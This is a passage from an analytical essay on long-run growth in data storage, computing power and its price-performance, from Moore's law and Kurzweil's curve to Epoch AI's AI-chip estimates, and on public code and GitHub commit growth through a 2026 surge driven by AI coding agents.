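In the interview, Hilbert was confident about extending the trends by a couple of years, and estimated that storage was about 600 exabytes in early 2011. His lecture slides, *The Theory, Practice and Limits of Big Data for the Social Sciences*, give about 5 zettabytes for 2014. That implies growth of about 50% a year from 295 exabytes in 2007. At the old rate of 25% a year, storage would have reached only 1.4 zettabytes in 2014.

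Storage may have accelerated, but the slides also give a doubling time of 2.5 years for stored digital information. At that pace, the 2007 total would have reached about 2 zettabytes by 2014. This is inconsistent with the slides' 2014 figure, so that figure is weak evidence for a new growth rate, though both the figure and the doubling time suggest faster growth than before. Hilbert also updated the telecommunication series in 2014, for 172 countries, and again in 2017. The updates that he and López list do not extend the computing series.

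### Extending the computing trend to 2026

Anyone who wants a current figure for general-purpose computing from this series has to extrapolate over 19 years:

6.4 × 10¹⁸ × 1.58¹⁹ ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁸ × 5,950 ≈ 3.8 × 10²² instructions per second

This roughly 6,000-fold rise is calculated from the per-person rate, which leaves out population growth. At the world total's rate of 61% a year, capacity rises about 8,500-fold to 5.4 × 10²². The choice of series matters far more than the choice between these rates. Application-specific computing, extended at 86% a year, reaches 2.5 × 10²⁵, about 650 times the first result.

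A calculation by Grace (2016) for AI Impacts gives reason to distrust the higher number. She multiplied extrapolated estimates of the world's computing hardware by the price of computing, about $3 for a billion operations per second. The hardware would have been worth between 40% and 4,000% of world wealth. Extending the application-specific series alone to 2016 gives about 5 × 10²² instructions per second, worth $150 trillion at that price, or 60% of world wealth by her figure. Either growth must have slowed, the 2007 estimate was too high, or an instruction is worth much less than the operation Grace priced.

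The research organisation Epoch AI uses sales data to estimate the total computing capacity of AI chips, which it expresses as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip introduced in 2022. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the total passed 15 million in January 2026. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford University's AI Index gives 17.1 million for early 2026 and growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 17.1 million perform about 1.7 × 10²². If the stock has since grown between 2.6- and 3.3-fold a year, it reached roughly 40 million H100-equivalents, or 4 × 10²² operations per second, by December 2026.

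This is close to the extrapolated 3.8 × 10²², but the match is mostly a coincidence. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the AI stock in early 2022 was about 1.4 × 10²⁰, roughly one-fortieth of the value on the 58%-a-year trend line. Because the AI stock grows so much faster than the trend line, it had to cross the line at some point, so the crossing does not confirm the trend.

The two numbers also measure different things. Hilbert and López's unit comes from a benchmark for ordinary processors, whose instructions include moving data and making decisions as well as arithmetic. The H100 figure is a peak rate for low-precision arithmetic, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. The 3.8 × 10²² forecast covers different machines from Epoch AI's count, which includes AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon but leaves out the personal computers and phones that dominate the general-purpose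 series. Many AI chips descend from graphics processors, which Hilbert and López put in the application-specific group.

Counting chips has the same problem, because chips vary greatly in power. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* in August 2026 that data centres held about 20 million AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips, which together had the power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

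Even for the same chips, growth depends on what is measured. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, peak capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's estimate of how many requests from AI agents the chips could serve at once grew 4.6-fold, because it also reflects memory and the connections between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on this index, reports that in a check with one AI model, real throughput was about half the calculated value.

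By any of these measures, AI computing is growing much faster than general-purpose computing did between 1986 and 2007, but not at a constant rate. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025. If additions keep growing at their current pace, the stock's growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year. It would then double every nine months, half the doubling time of Hilbert and López's general-purpose series.

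## Computing power per dollar, from Kurzweil's curve to AI chips

Spending on computing cannot grow faster than the economy forever, so long-range forecasts rely on price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys. Ray Kurzweil's chart of price-performance, which starts around 1900, is the best known. Moore's law is narrower than Kurzweil's curve, though people often confuse the two.

### Moore's law

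Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, wrote in 1965 about the number of components on a chip. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) reconstructs his reasoning. A chip with few components cost almost as much to make as one with more, but very complex chips often came out faulty, so the cost per component was lowest at a number in between. That number was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. Moore saw it doubling roughly every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

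In 1975 Moore revised the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. He also changed its subject from the chip with the lowest cost per component to the most complex chip. By Moore's account, the famous 18-month figure came from a colleague at Intel, who combined the two-year doubling with rising clock speeds.

By the 1990s, people used "Moore's law" for the power of a processor, the power of a whole computer and computing power per dollar. Each broader use adds assumptions. The first IBM PC's processor took about 12 clock cycles per instruction, while its successors carried out several instructions per cycle, so neither transistor count nor clock speed is a direct measure of useful work. Computing power per dollar also depends on competition, profit margins and the computer's other components.

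### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one episode in a longer history in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and in later books. He plots the calculations per second that $1,000 buys on a logarithmic scale. His listed sources for this plot, titled *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations per Second per $1,000, Logarithmic Plot*, include online chronologies of computing, a magazine article and a US Army history of the Army's early computers.

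The chart covers five technologies, which Kurzweil calls "paradigms" in Edge's *One Half an Argument*: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could no longer shrink the tubes and keep the vacuum. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth paradigm. In his view, each technology follows an S-curve, the pressure to find a successor grows as its limits become apparent, and the successive S-curves form one continuing curve.

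Growth in computing power per dollar stalls if a new technology isn't ready when the previous one stops improving. If every technology adds the same number of doublings in the same number of years, the combined curve is roughly exponential. It accelerates only if later technologies double it faster. A chart of past machines cannot show how likely a delay is, because it includes only the technologies that succeeded.

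Ka-Ping Yee, in *Progress in computational power*, replotted the data from Kurzweil's 1999 book and found that they still curve slightly upward on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil later fitted a formula to such data. With S as calculations per second per $1,000, it is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This formula implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. Kurzweil describes it more loosely as three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle and one year by 2005.

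### Kurzweil's model

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, derives this kind of curve from a few assumptions. V is the speed of computation per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and speed both grow exponentially. To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that N also grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

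dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate of W is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t))

Unlike a hyperbola, this curve stays finite at every date.

The model implies that the growth rate of computing should rise as fast as spending on it, which Kurzweil's own data can test. In his fitted formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2% a year. Spending on computing must have grown faster than that in the twentieth century, because the world economy did and computing took a rising share of it. If spending had grown by only 5% a year, the model's growth rate would have risen 130-fold in a century. The model therefore reproduces the general shape of the curve but overstates how fast the growth rate rises.

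It also depends heavily on V rising in exact proportion to W. If V is instead proportional to W^b, then dW/dt is proportional to W^b, and with constant spending, growth is exponential only if b is 1. If b is one-half, knowledge eventually grows with the square of time and speed only linearly. If b is 2, knowledge and speed both reach infinity at a finite date.

Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects: a better circuit, better wiring, a better processor design and a better algorithm each multiply V by some factor. But if speed grows exponentially with knowledge, the equation becomes dW/dt = C^W, which reaches infinity at t = 1/ln C when W starts at zero. Kurzweil rejects that result because infinite knowledge seems impossible with finite matter and energy, and because the data look like a double exponential. He also obtains a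 double exponential by adding a term of the form W log W for network effects, so in effect he chooses the equation to fit the curve. He does not examine the opposite possibility, that each advance is harder than the last and b is below 1, although the growing research effort behind Moore's law makes it a serious one.

The chart also doesn't show that computers speed up their own improvement. If one innovation a year lets each dollar buy 1.5 times as much computing, price-performance grows by 50% a year without any feedback. Kurzweil has no separate measure of W, which he would need to tell the two explanations apart.

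### Tuomi's critique and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi doubted that there was a regular trend to explain. One of his objections was that the trend depends on which chips are plotted and how they are dated. Memory chips gained transistors much faster than processors did, and a chip stays on sale for about a decade while its price falls sharply. A 16-kilobit memory chip belongs in 1976 if chips are dated by availability, but perhaps in 1983 if they are dated by volume shipped. Most charts don't state which rule they follow, so their makers can choose dates that make the trend look more regular.

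He also fitted separate trends to Intel's processors. Their transistor count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Differences of this size matter over long periods, because in forty years a quantity that doubles every year grows about 100 million times as much as one that doubles every three years.

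But Tuomi's segments make progress look slower than it was. Separate fits can leave out the jumps between processor families, such as those from putting cache memory on the chip. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is 14 doublings, or one about every 24 months on average. That is close to Moore's 1975 forecast, but much slower than the popular figure of 18 months.

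Tuomi's evidence on prices bears more directly on Kurzweil. Economists adjust computer prices for quality, for example by estimating how much buyers pay for extra speed or memory. By about 1990, their studies mostly showed quality-adjusted prices falling by 20% to 30% a year. Tuomi translates this into halving times of 45 and 32 months, but he uses the formula for growth instead of decline. The correct halving times are 37 months for a 20% annual fall and 23 months for a 30% fall. Both are still longer than 18 months, and prices would have to fall by 37% a year to halve that quickly.

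In 2003 Tuomi extended his criticism to Kurzweil's claims about accelerating change. Kurzweil replied with his own figures of 22 doublings in 36 years, or one every 19 to 20 months. This is a four-million-fold gain, averaging 53% a year.

Some of Tuomi's own sources support a rate like that. In one price index he cites, quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 35% a year from 1985 to 1996, halving every 19 months. In another, desktop computer prices fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. The last rate halves the price in 16 months. But measured by a different method, PC prices fell by only 17% a year in the late 1990s.

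Kurzweil's count is good evidence against the claim that computing never improved at anything like the popular rate. But it is an average over 36 years, so it can't show that the improvement was steady, let alone accelerating. Tuomi shows that the improvement was irregular, but his price series for whole computers include screens, disks and cases, and AI forecasters mainly need the price of the computation itself.

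### Two centuries of computing costs

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measured the price of computing power for 253 devices, from manual calculation to the personal computers of 2006. One unit of his index of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For later machines, he linked a series of tests, ending with modern benchmarks that include chess and fluid dynamics. As a check, he ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person on this test, compared with 410 billion times in the linked index.

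The price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of that fall came after 1944, the most likely year for a break in the trend according to his statistical test. The table converts his estimated rates into growth in computing power per dollar and compares them with Kurzweil's formula.

| Period | Annual growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula, around the middle of the period |
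|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years | 3.2 years (in 1920) |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Nordhaus's rates add up to about 25 doublings over the 36 years to 2003, a few more than Kurzweil counted, so Kurzweil's average was reasonable, even slightly cautious. But Nordhaus's data show little sign of Kurzweil's smooth acceleration. Growth slowed for three decades after the 1940s, then jumped, then slowed again. The two series differ most before 1945, when the data are worst. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, and Nordhaus considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies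 from before 1940.

Nordhaus also compared his results with the official statistics. From 1969 to 2004, the US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell by 17% a year relative to other prices, while his measure fell by 40% a year over almost the same period. Part of the difference arises because a computer's price covers more than computation. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor. But Nordhaus estimated that excluding the extras would change the fall over four decades only from 36% to 38% a year. The larger reason is that official statisticians track the prices of components and features, while Nordhaus measures how fast the machine performs a task. Much of Tuomi's disagreement with Kurzweil is also about which of these to measure.

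### A statistical test for acceleration

Physicists and engineers at the Santa Fe Institute tested for acceleration more formally. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, took six series on storage, transmission and computation, five of which start in the nineteenth century. Three of the series measure performance and three measure performance relative to cost. They kept only the data points that set a new record and fitted the curve

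y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year and reaches zero at a finite date. In all six series, λ was significantly below zero, so a single exponential did not fit. The margins of error on the dates when the doubling time would reach zero were too wide for those estimates to be meaningful.

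Nagy and colleagues then compared the hyperbola with two other curves, Kurzweil's double exponential and two exponentials joined at a break. By the same information criterion that Bornmann and colleagues used for scientific publications, the joined exponentials did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to rank the curves with any confidence.

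A single exponential can therefore fit the record poorly without supporting Kurzweil's claim that growth keeps accelerating. If computing hardly improved before the 1940s and then grew at a constant average rate, the record as a whole is superexponential, but growth has not accelerated since then. Nagy and colleagues argue against using the two-part curve to forecast, because a forecaster who allows one break has no basis for ruling out another. That is a good objection to any confident forecast from these data, including one from a smoother curve.

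### The slowdown after 2008

Their data also end before the clearest evidence of a slowdown. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project on the future of AI, compares four long-run data sets. It reports that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous quarter-century. Since the 1940s, it had grown tenfold about every five years when measured in instructions per second, and every 7.7 years when measured in floating-point operations, the arithmetic on fractional numbers that scientific programs and AI use. Two of the four data sets draw on the same collection by the roboticist Hans Moravec, so the agreement between data sets is weaker support than it appears.

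In November 2017 Grace (2017) reported that a tenfold gain in computing power per dollar was taking about twelve years. AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017), which gives the details, concentrates on graphics chips, then the cheapest source of computing. Manufacturers' peak figures for 32-bit arithmetic suggested a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, and results from the benchmark firm Passmark suggested one every 12 years. A forecaster in 2007 who expected the old rate to continue for another decade would have overestimated computing power per dollar in 2017 by a factor of about 46.

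Grace warned that the data were bad. An error of a factor of a thousand hardly matters on a chart that spans ten or fifteen powers of ten, but errors of a factor of three can hide a recent trend. Prices conflicted, benchmarks changed but kept the same name, and current hardware often looked cheaper than the old trends predicted even though progress looked slower. She still thought the slowdown was probably real. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) included new types of chips and cloud computing, and they agree that the fall in costs slowed, but only from the mid-2010s.

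Part of the apparent slowdown comes from the choice of number format. A 32-bit operation uses more precise numbers than a 16-bit one and takes more circuitry. Neural networks tolerate low precision, so chip designers have put much of their effort into low-precision arithmetic. At the rates given in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), a tenfold gain in graphics chips' computing power per dollar would take 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit, and 5 years for 16-bit "fused multiply-add", the combined multiplication and addition that makes up most of a neural network's computation.

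Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* also finds faster progress in the chips that AI researchers use than in the best graphics chips overall. The table shows all these estimates as doubling times. The last three rows are from Epoch AI and the others are from AI Impacts.

| Hardware and measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All computers, quarter-century to 2015 | 1.2 years |
| Graphics chips, 32-bit peak, about 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 years |
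| Graphics chips, Passmark benchmark, to 2017 | 3.7 years |
| Graphics chips, 32-bit peak, to 2019 | 5.1 years |
| Graphics chips, 16-bit peak, to 2019 | 3.0 years |
| Graphics chips, 16-bit fused multiply-add, to 2019 | 1.5 years |
| Best graphics chips | 2.95 years |
| Graphics chips common in AI research | 2.07 years |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

### AI chips since 2023

The last row comes from Epoch AI's newest series, which covers 24 AI chips and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. Because the series is so short, that one switch accounts for most of the growth. But the rate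 is similar over a longer span. Nvidia's GB300, on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also 49% a year.

Spending on these chips grew much faster than their performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $3.8 billion on them in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold increase. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth in computing power sold came from spending.

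To account for different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the product is the same for both, and switching to the lower precision doesn't raise measured performance. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks 32-bit arithmetic instead, and cautions that AI training usually runs at lower precision and therefore faster than its chart shows.

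All these figures are theoretical peaks. A chip reaches its peak only if data arrive fast enough, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. On Nvidia's data-centre chips, memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double. When memory limits performance, a buyer gains less from a new chip than one would expect from these figures.

The series also don't measure what many users pay. Our World in Data and Epoch AI both use purchase prices and leave out electricity, cooling and the rest of the data centre. For Google's and Amazon's chips, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they are for customers who rent them. Rental prices can be far higher and can fall at a different rate. AI Impacts estimated that renting computing power in 2015 cost about a hundred times as much as owning it. The price of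 one Amazon server on a three-year contract then fell from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017. At that rate the price halves in under three years, which is faster than the purchase price of graphics chips was falling at the time.

### What the choice of curve does to a forecast for 2030

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a LessWrong post, shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. An exponential fitted to recent data implied that computing would be about 10 times cheaper by 2030, while a superexponential fitted to Kurzweil's chart implied closer to 1,000 times. The post's author describes the fit as eyeballed and regards the larger number as rough.

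Kurzweil's own formula gives about a 260-fold increase in computing power per dollar from 2023 to 2030. Two superexponential curves through much the same data therefore differ by a factor of four. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year, the increase would be 16-fold.

The case for the steeper curve is that recent data cover only one paradigm, graphics chips, which may be on the flat part of its S-curve, whereas the long chart includes several paradigm changes. The post's author adds that exponential forecasts a decade ahead would have been consistently wrong throughout the past century. Nordhaus's data only partly support this. An exponential forecast made in 1985 would have been far too low, but those made in 1965, 1975 and 1995 would have been too high, and superexponential forecasts made in those years would have been even higher.

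The post also assumes that the trend had continued to 2023. Its newest data point, a $270 AMD graphics card, delivers about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000. That is about 1/130 of the value Kurzweil's formula gives for that year, a gap that is easy to miss on a chart spanning more than twenty powers of ten. A former chip designer noted in the comments that, in Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware, successive hundredfold gains had taken 6, 9 and 11 years. The list points to lengthening doubling times, though AI Impacts considers it dubious.

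Other commenters raised physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The author replied that prices can fall through cheaper manufacturing even if chips stop improving. Lower profit margins could also reduce prices. One commenter put Nvidia's margin at 80% to 90% of the sale price. If that is right, selling at cost would make its chips five to ten times cheaper, but that can happen only once and is far short of a 1,000-fold drop.

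In the first years of the forecast, from early 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI's average rose 2.5-fold, almost exactly the pace needed for a tenfold gain by 2030. Kurzweil's formula implies about an eightfold rise over the same period. The doubling each year since mid-2024 is closer to his curve, but to match it, that pace would have to continue, and increase, after the switch to Blackwell is complete.

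### Kurzweil's $1,000 computer

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, which he estimated was enough for a functional simulation of the human brain. One cent would buy the same amount around 2037, and $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ around 2049, enough for ten billion brains. Even if the hardware arrived on schedule, that would not show that it was enough to produce human-level AI.

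Computing power did not reach 10¹⁶ operations per second per $1,000 in 2023. According to figures in the comments on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card, had a peak of 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about 4 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, which is short of the threshold by a factor of 24. In 32-bit arithmetic, the card fell short by a factor of nearly 200.

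By the end of 2025, the average AI chip in Epoch AI's series provided 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second for $1,000. That is less than the RTX 4090 provides, because data-centre chips cost more. Another year of growth at 49% would bring the average to about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by the end of 2026, about one-fortieth of the level Kurzweil expected for 2023. Google's TPU v6e, the best value in the series, reached 4.5 × 10¹⁴ in 2025, priced at Google's own cost.

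The comparison favors Kurzweil by counting low-precision operations at their theoretical peak and leaving out the price of the rest of the computer. But it also works against him, because Yee's version of the chart is in 1999 dollars. Since $1,000 in 1999 is worth nearly $2,000 today, the shortfall could be half as large. The table extrapolates the average AI chip's computing power per dollar from the end of 2025, assuming growth of 49% a year.

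| Milestone | Kurzweil's date | Date at 49% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 | 2023 | 2036 |
| 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one cent | 2037 | 2065 |
| 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 | 2049 | 2094 |

The first milestone would come in about 2031 if the extrapolation starts from the RTX 4090. The later milestones are delayed more because Kurzweil's growth rate keeps rising and the table's does not.

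*Singularity missed* (2024), a sceptic's blog post, concludes that Kurzweil's chart is off by at least 23 years. It starts from the chart's label for an insect brain, a level of capability that $1,000 should have bought long ago. This test is harsher than counting calculations because it depends on both what an insect's brain can do and how many calculations that takes. Kurzweil's own figures show how uncertain it is to convert a brain's abilities into calculations. He estimated that simulating every neuron in a human brain would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, 1,000 times more than simulating only the function of each region. That difference adds nearly nine years to the forecast on his accelerating curve, or 17 years if computing power per dollar grows by 49% a year.

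## Growth in the amount of software

"Growth in software" can mean more code, more capable programs or more efficient algorithms, and these don't have to grow together. A better algorithm can be shorter than the one it replaces, and a program can double in length without doing anything new. Forecasts of takeoff depend on capability and efficiency, but the amount of code is the easiest to measure because programmers keep detailed records of their changes. With systems such as Git, they save each set of changes as a "commit", which can be anything from a one-letter correction to the addition of a thousand files.

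### Forty years of public code

*Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) contains the most thorough count. It uses data from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of publicly available source code. On 13 February 2018, the date of the copy used, the archive held 3.98 billion different files and 943 million different commits from 46.4 million sources, and it included a full mirror of GitHub, the largest code-hosting site.

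Programmers often copy code, so adding up the files in every project would count the same text many times. Software Heritage avoids this by giving each file a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed only from its contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so the archive stores them once. It treats commits the same way. Rousseau and colleagues then went through the commits in date order and assigned each file to the earliest commit that contained it.

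The numbers were small and irregular until 1999, when the first popular code-hosting site, SourceForge, opened. After that, new commits and new files both grew exponentially, with remarkable regularity, for almost twenty years. The fitted lines, with t as the calendar year, are

new commits = 60e^(0.27(t − 1970))

new files = 2.5e^(0.37(t − 1970))

Commits therefore grew by 31% a year, doubling about every 30 months, while files grew by 45% a year, doubling about every 22 months. If the lines show monthly numbers, they add up to 1.2 billion commits and 4.4 billion files by February 2018. These totals are slightly higher than the archive's, as one would expect, because its crawlers had not yet collected the newest code.

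A "new file" in this count is often an old file with a small change. Any edit changes the file's hash, so a file edited 50 times can count as 51 files. The series therefore measures how often people changed public code more than how much of it there was.

Lines of code are a more direct measure of size. Rousseau and colleagues cite a study of over 4,000 open and closed-source projects, which grew by 20% to 22% a year, doubling about every 42 months. But that study did not separate new code from code copied from elsewhere, which can be a large share of the total. They also cite a study of more than 4 million GitHub projects in which almost 70% of the code consisted of exact copies of files, even though the sample excluded "forks", which are declared copies of whole projects.

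False dates are a minor problem for the archive's series because errors on this scale could not produce a twenty-year trend. Rousseau and colleagues relied on the date recorded on each commit, which a programmer can forge or software can corrupt when a project moves to a new system. About 0.75% of the data had the date 1 January 1970, the zero point of many computer clocks, and 0.1% had dates in the future.

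Coverage matters more, because the archive holds only code that people published, and hosting sites made publishing much easier during the period of regular growth. Some of the 45% annual growth may be code that programmers would previously have kept private. Private projects still account for 81.5% of contributions on GitHub, according to the company's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025). Rousseau and colleagues also kept projects that are not software, such as documents that people write together on GitHub.

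The trend weakened soon after they measured it. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2023) reports just over 14 billion different files for February 2023, while the fitted growth rate implied 25 billion. The actual doubling time since 2018 was about 33 months, though the slowdown may be partly due to crawlers falling behind. A separate count suggests that the slowdown was real. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (WIPO, 2026), a post by the UN's intellectual property agency, reports that activity in public GitHub projects grew by about 19% a year from 2019 to 2025. That count excludes China and unproductive automated activity.

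### The surge of 2026

GitHub reported 986 million commits for the year to August 2025, up 25%. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, compared 1 billion commits in 2025 with 275 million a week, a pace of 14 billion a year. *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026), on the technology blog Daring Fireball, treated this as a 14-fold increase.

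Daigle almost certainly compared counts of different things. GitHub's activity figures for 2025 covered only public projects unless it noted otherwise, according to @IT's Japanese report *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」*. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* also gives 986 million as the number of both commits and "pushes", which are uploads that can each contain many commits.

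GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), published in October, allows a fairer comparison because its totals include private projects. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) lists those totals, which show 12.9 billion commits in 2025, or 248 million a week. Daigle's figure of 275 million a week was only 11% above the 2025 average, and the big increase came later.

| GitHub activity | 2024 | 2025 | Year to September 2026 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
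|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 10.0 billion | 12.9 billion | 34.3 billion | 29% | 166% |
| Pushes | 5.2 billion | 6.7 billion | 17.9 billion | 29% | 167% |
| Merged pull requests | 402 million | 538 million | 1.3 billion | 34% | about 140% |

In 2025, commits grew at nearly the 31% a year that Rousseau and colleagues had found. At that rate, there would have been 16.9 billion commits in 2026. GitHub counted twice as many, so commits grew as much in one year as they would have in 3.6 years on the old trend.

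The rise was steepest at the end. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026). *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) compares this with 1.4 billion in April and 2.9 billion in August, which would mean that commits more than doubled between August and September.

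Those monthly figures don't fit the annual total. If GitHub had 1.4 billion commits in every month up to April, 2.9 billion in each of the next four and 7.38 billion in September, the year's total would be 29 billion, not 34.3 billion. Unless commits were higher in some earlier month, the April and August figures must come from a narrower count, and part of the September increase reflects a change in what was counted.

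GitHub's totals also can't be compared directly with the Software Heritage trend, which covers only public code, from many sites, with duplicates removed. Public commits on GitHub are a closer match. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) gives 27.7 million for a week in late September 2025 and 57.8 million for a week in mid-March 2026, or about 120 million and 250 million a month. Extending the old trend to those dates gives about 210 million and 230 million a month. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that public activity had fallen well below the old trend by 2025, and that the first months of the surge only brought it back to that trend.

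### How much of the surge is AI

GitHub attributes the surge mainly to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents drafted more than 40% of new pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). Activity began to rise in January and jumped around June, as models improved and agents became able to work for days at a time.

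The increase in GitHub commits in 2026 came mostly from more commits per developer, which roughly doubled. The number of registered developers grew by about 25%, to 225 million. Through 2025, more code had come mostly from more people, as with scientific papers. Registered developers grew by 23% in 2025, which accounts for about four-fifths of that year's growth in commits on a logarithmic scale.

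The evidence for the first months of the surge is weaker. Conffab reports that AI coding tools marked only about 5% of public commits in March as their own. Those commits therefore account for less than a tenth of the doubling since September 2025. Many agents may leave no mark, but other causes could also have contributed.

Growth was also much slower on GitLab.com, a rival to GitHub, where pushes rose by 50% in a year, according to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026). Pushes to GitHub were 4.9 times as high in September 2026 as a year before. The world's software probably grew by less than GitHub's figures suggest.

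Agents also seem to split work into more commits. New GitHub projects with a configuration file for agents had, on average, eight times as many commits as those without one. Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala para seguir el* (2026), a Spanish report, points out that an agent may upload many rounds of changes for a single improvement, and that the eightfold difference does not show an equal gain in productivity.

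In an extreme case, the developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used AI to rewrite it in another programming language. Rickard's *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour* puts the pace at 695 commits an hour for two weeks, or more than 230,000 in all. The rewrite mostly reproduced a program that already existed, though it may well have been worthwhile.

### Whether more code speeds up progress

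New software is easier to write when programmers can reuse existing code. To compress a video or multiply matrices, for example, they can use a library, a ready-made collection of code, instead of writing the routine again. GitHub argues that public projects are important beyond their 18.5% share of contributions, because private projects depend on public libraries. The copying of 70% of code is also partly beneficial, because it saved programmers from writing the same code again.

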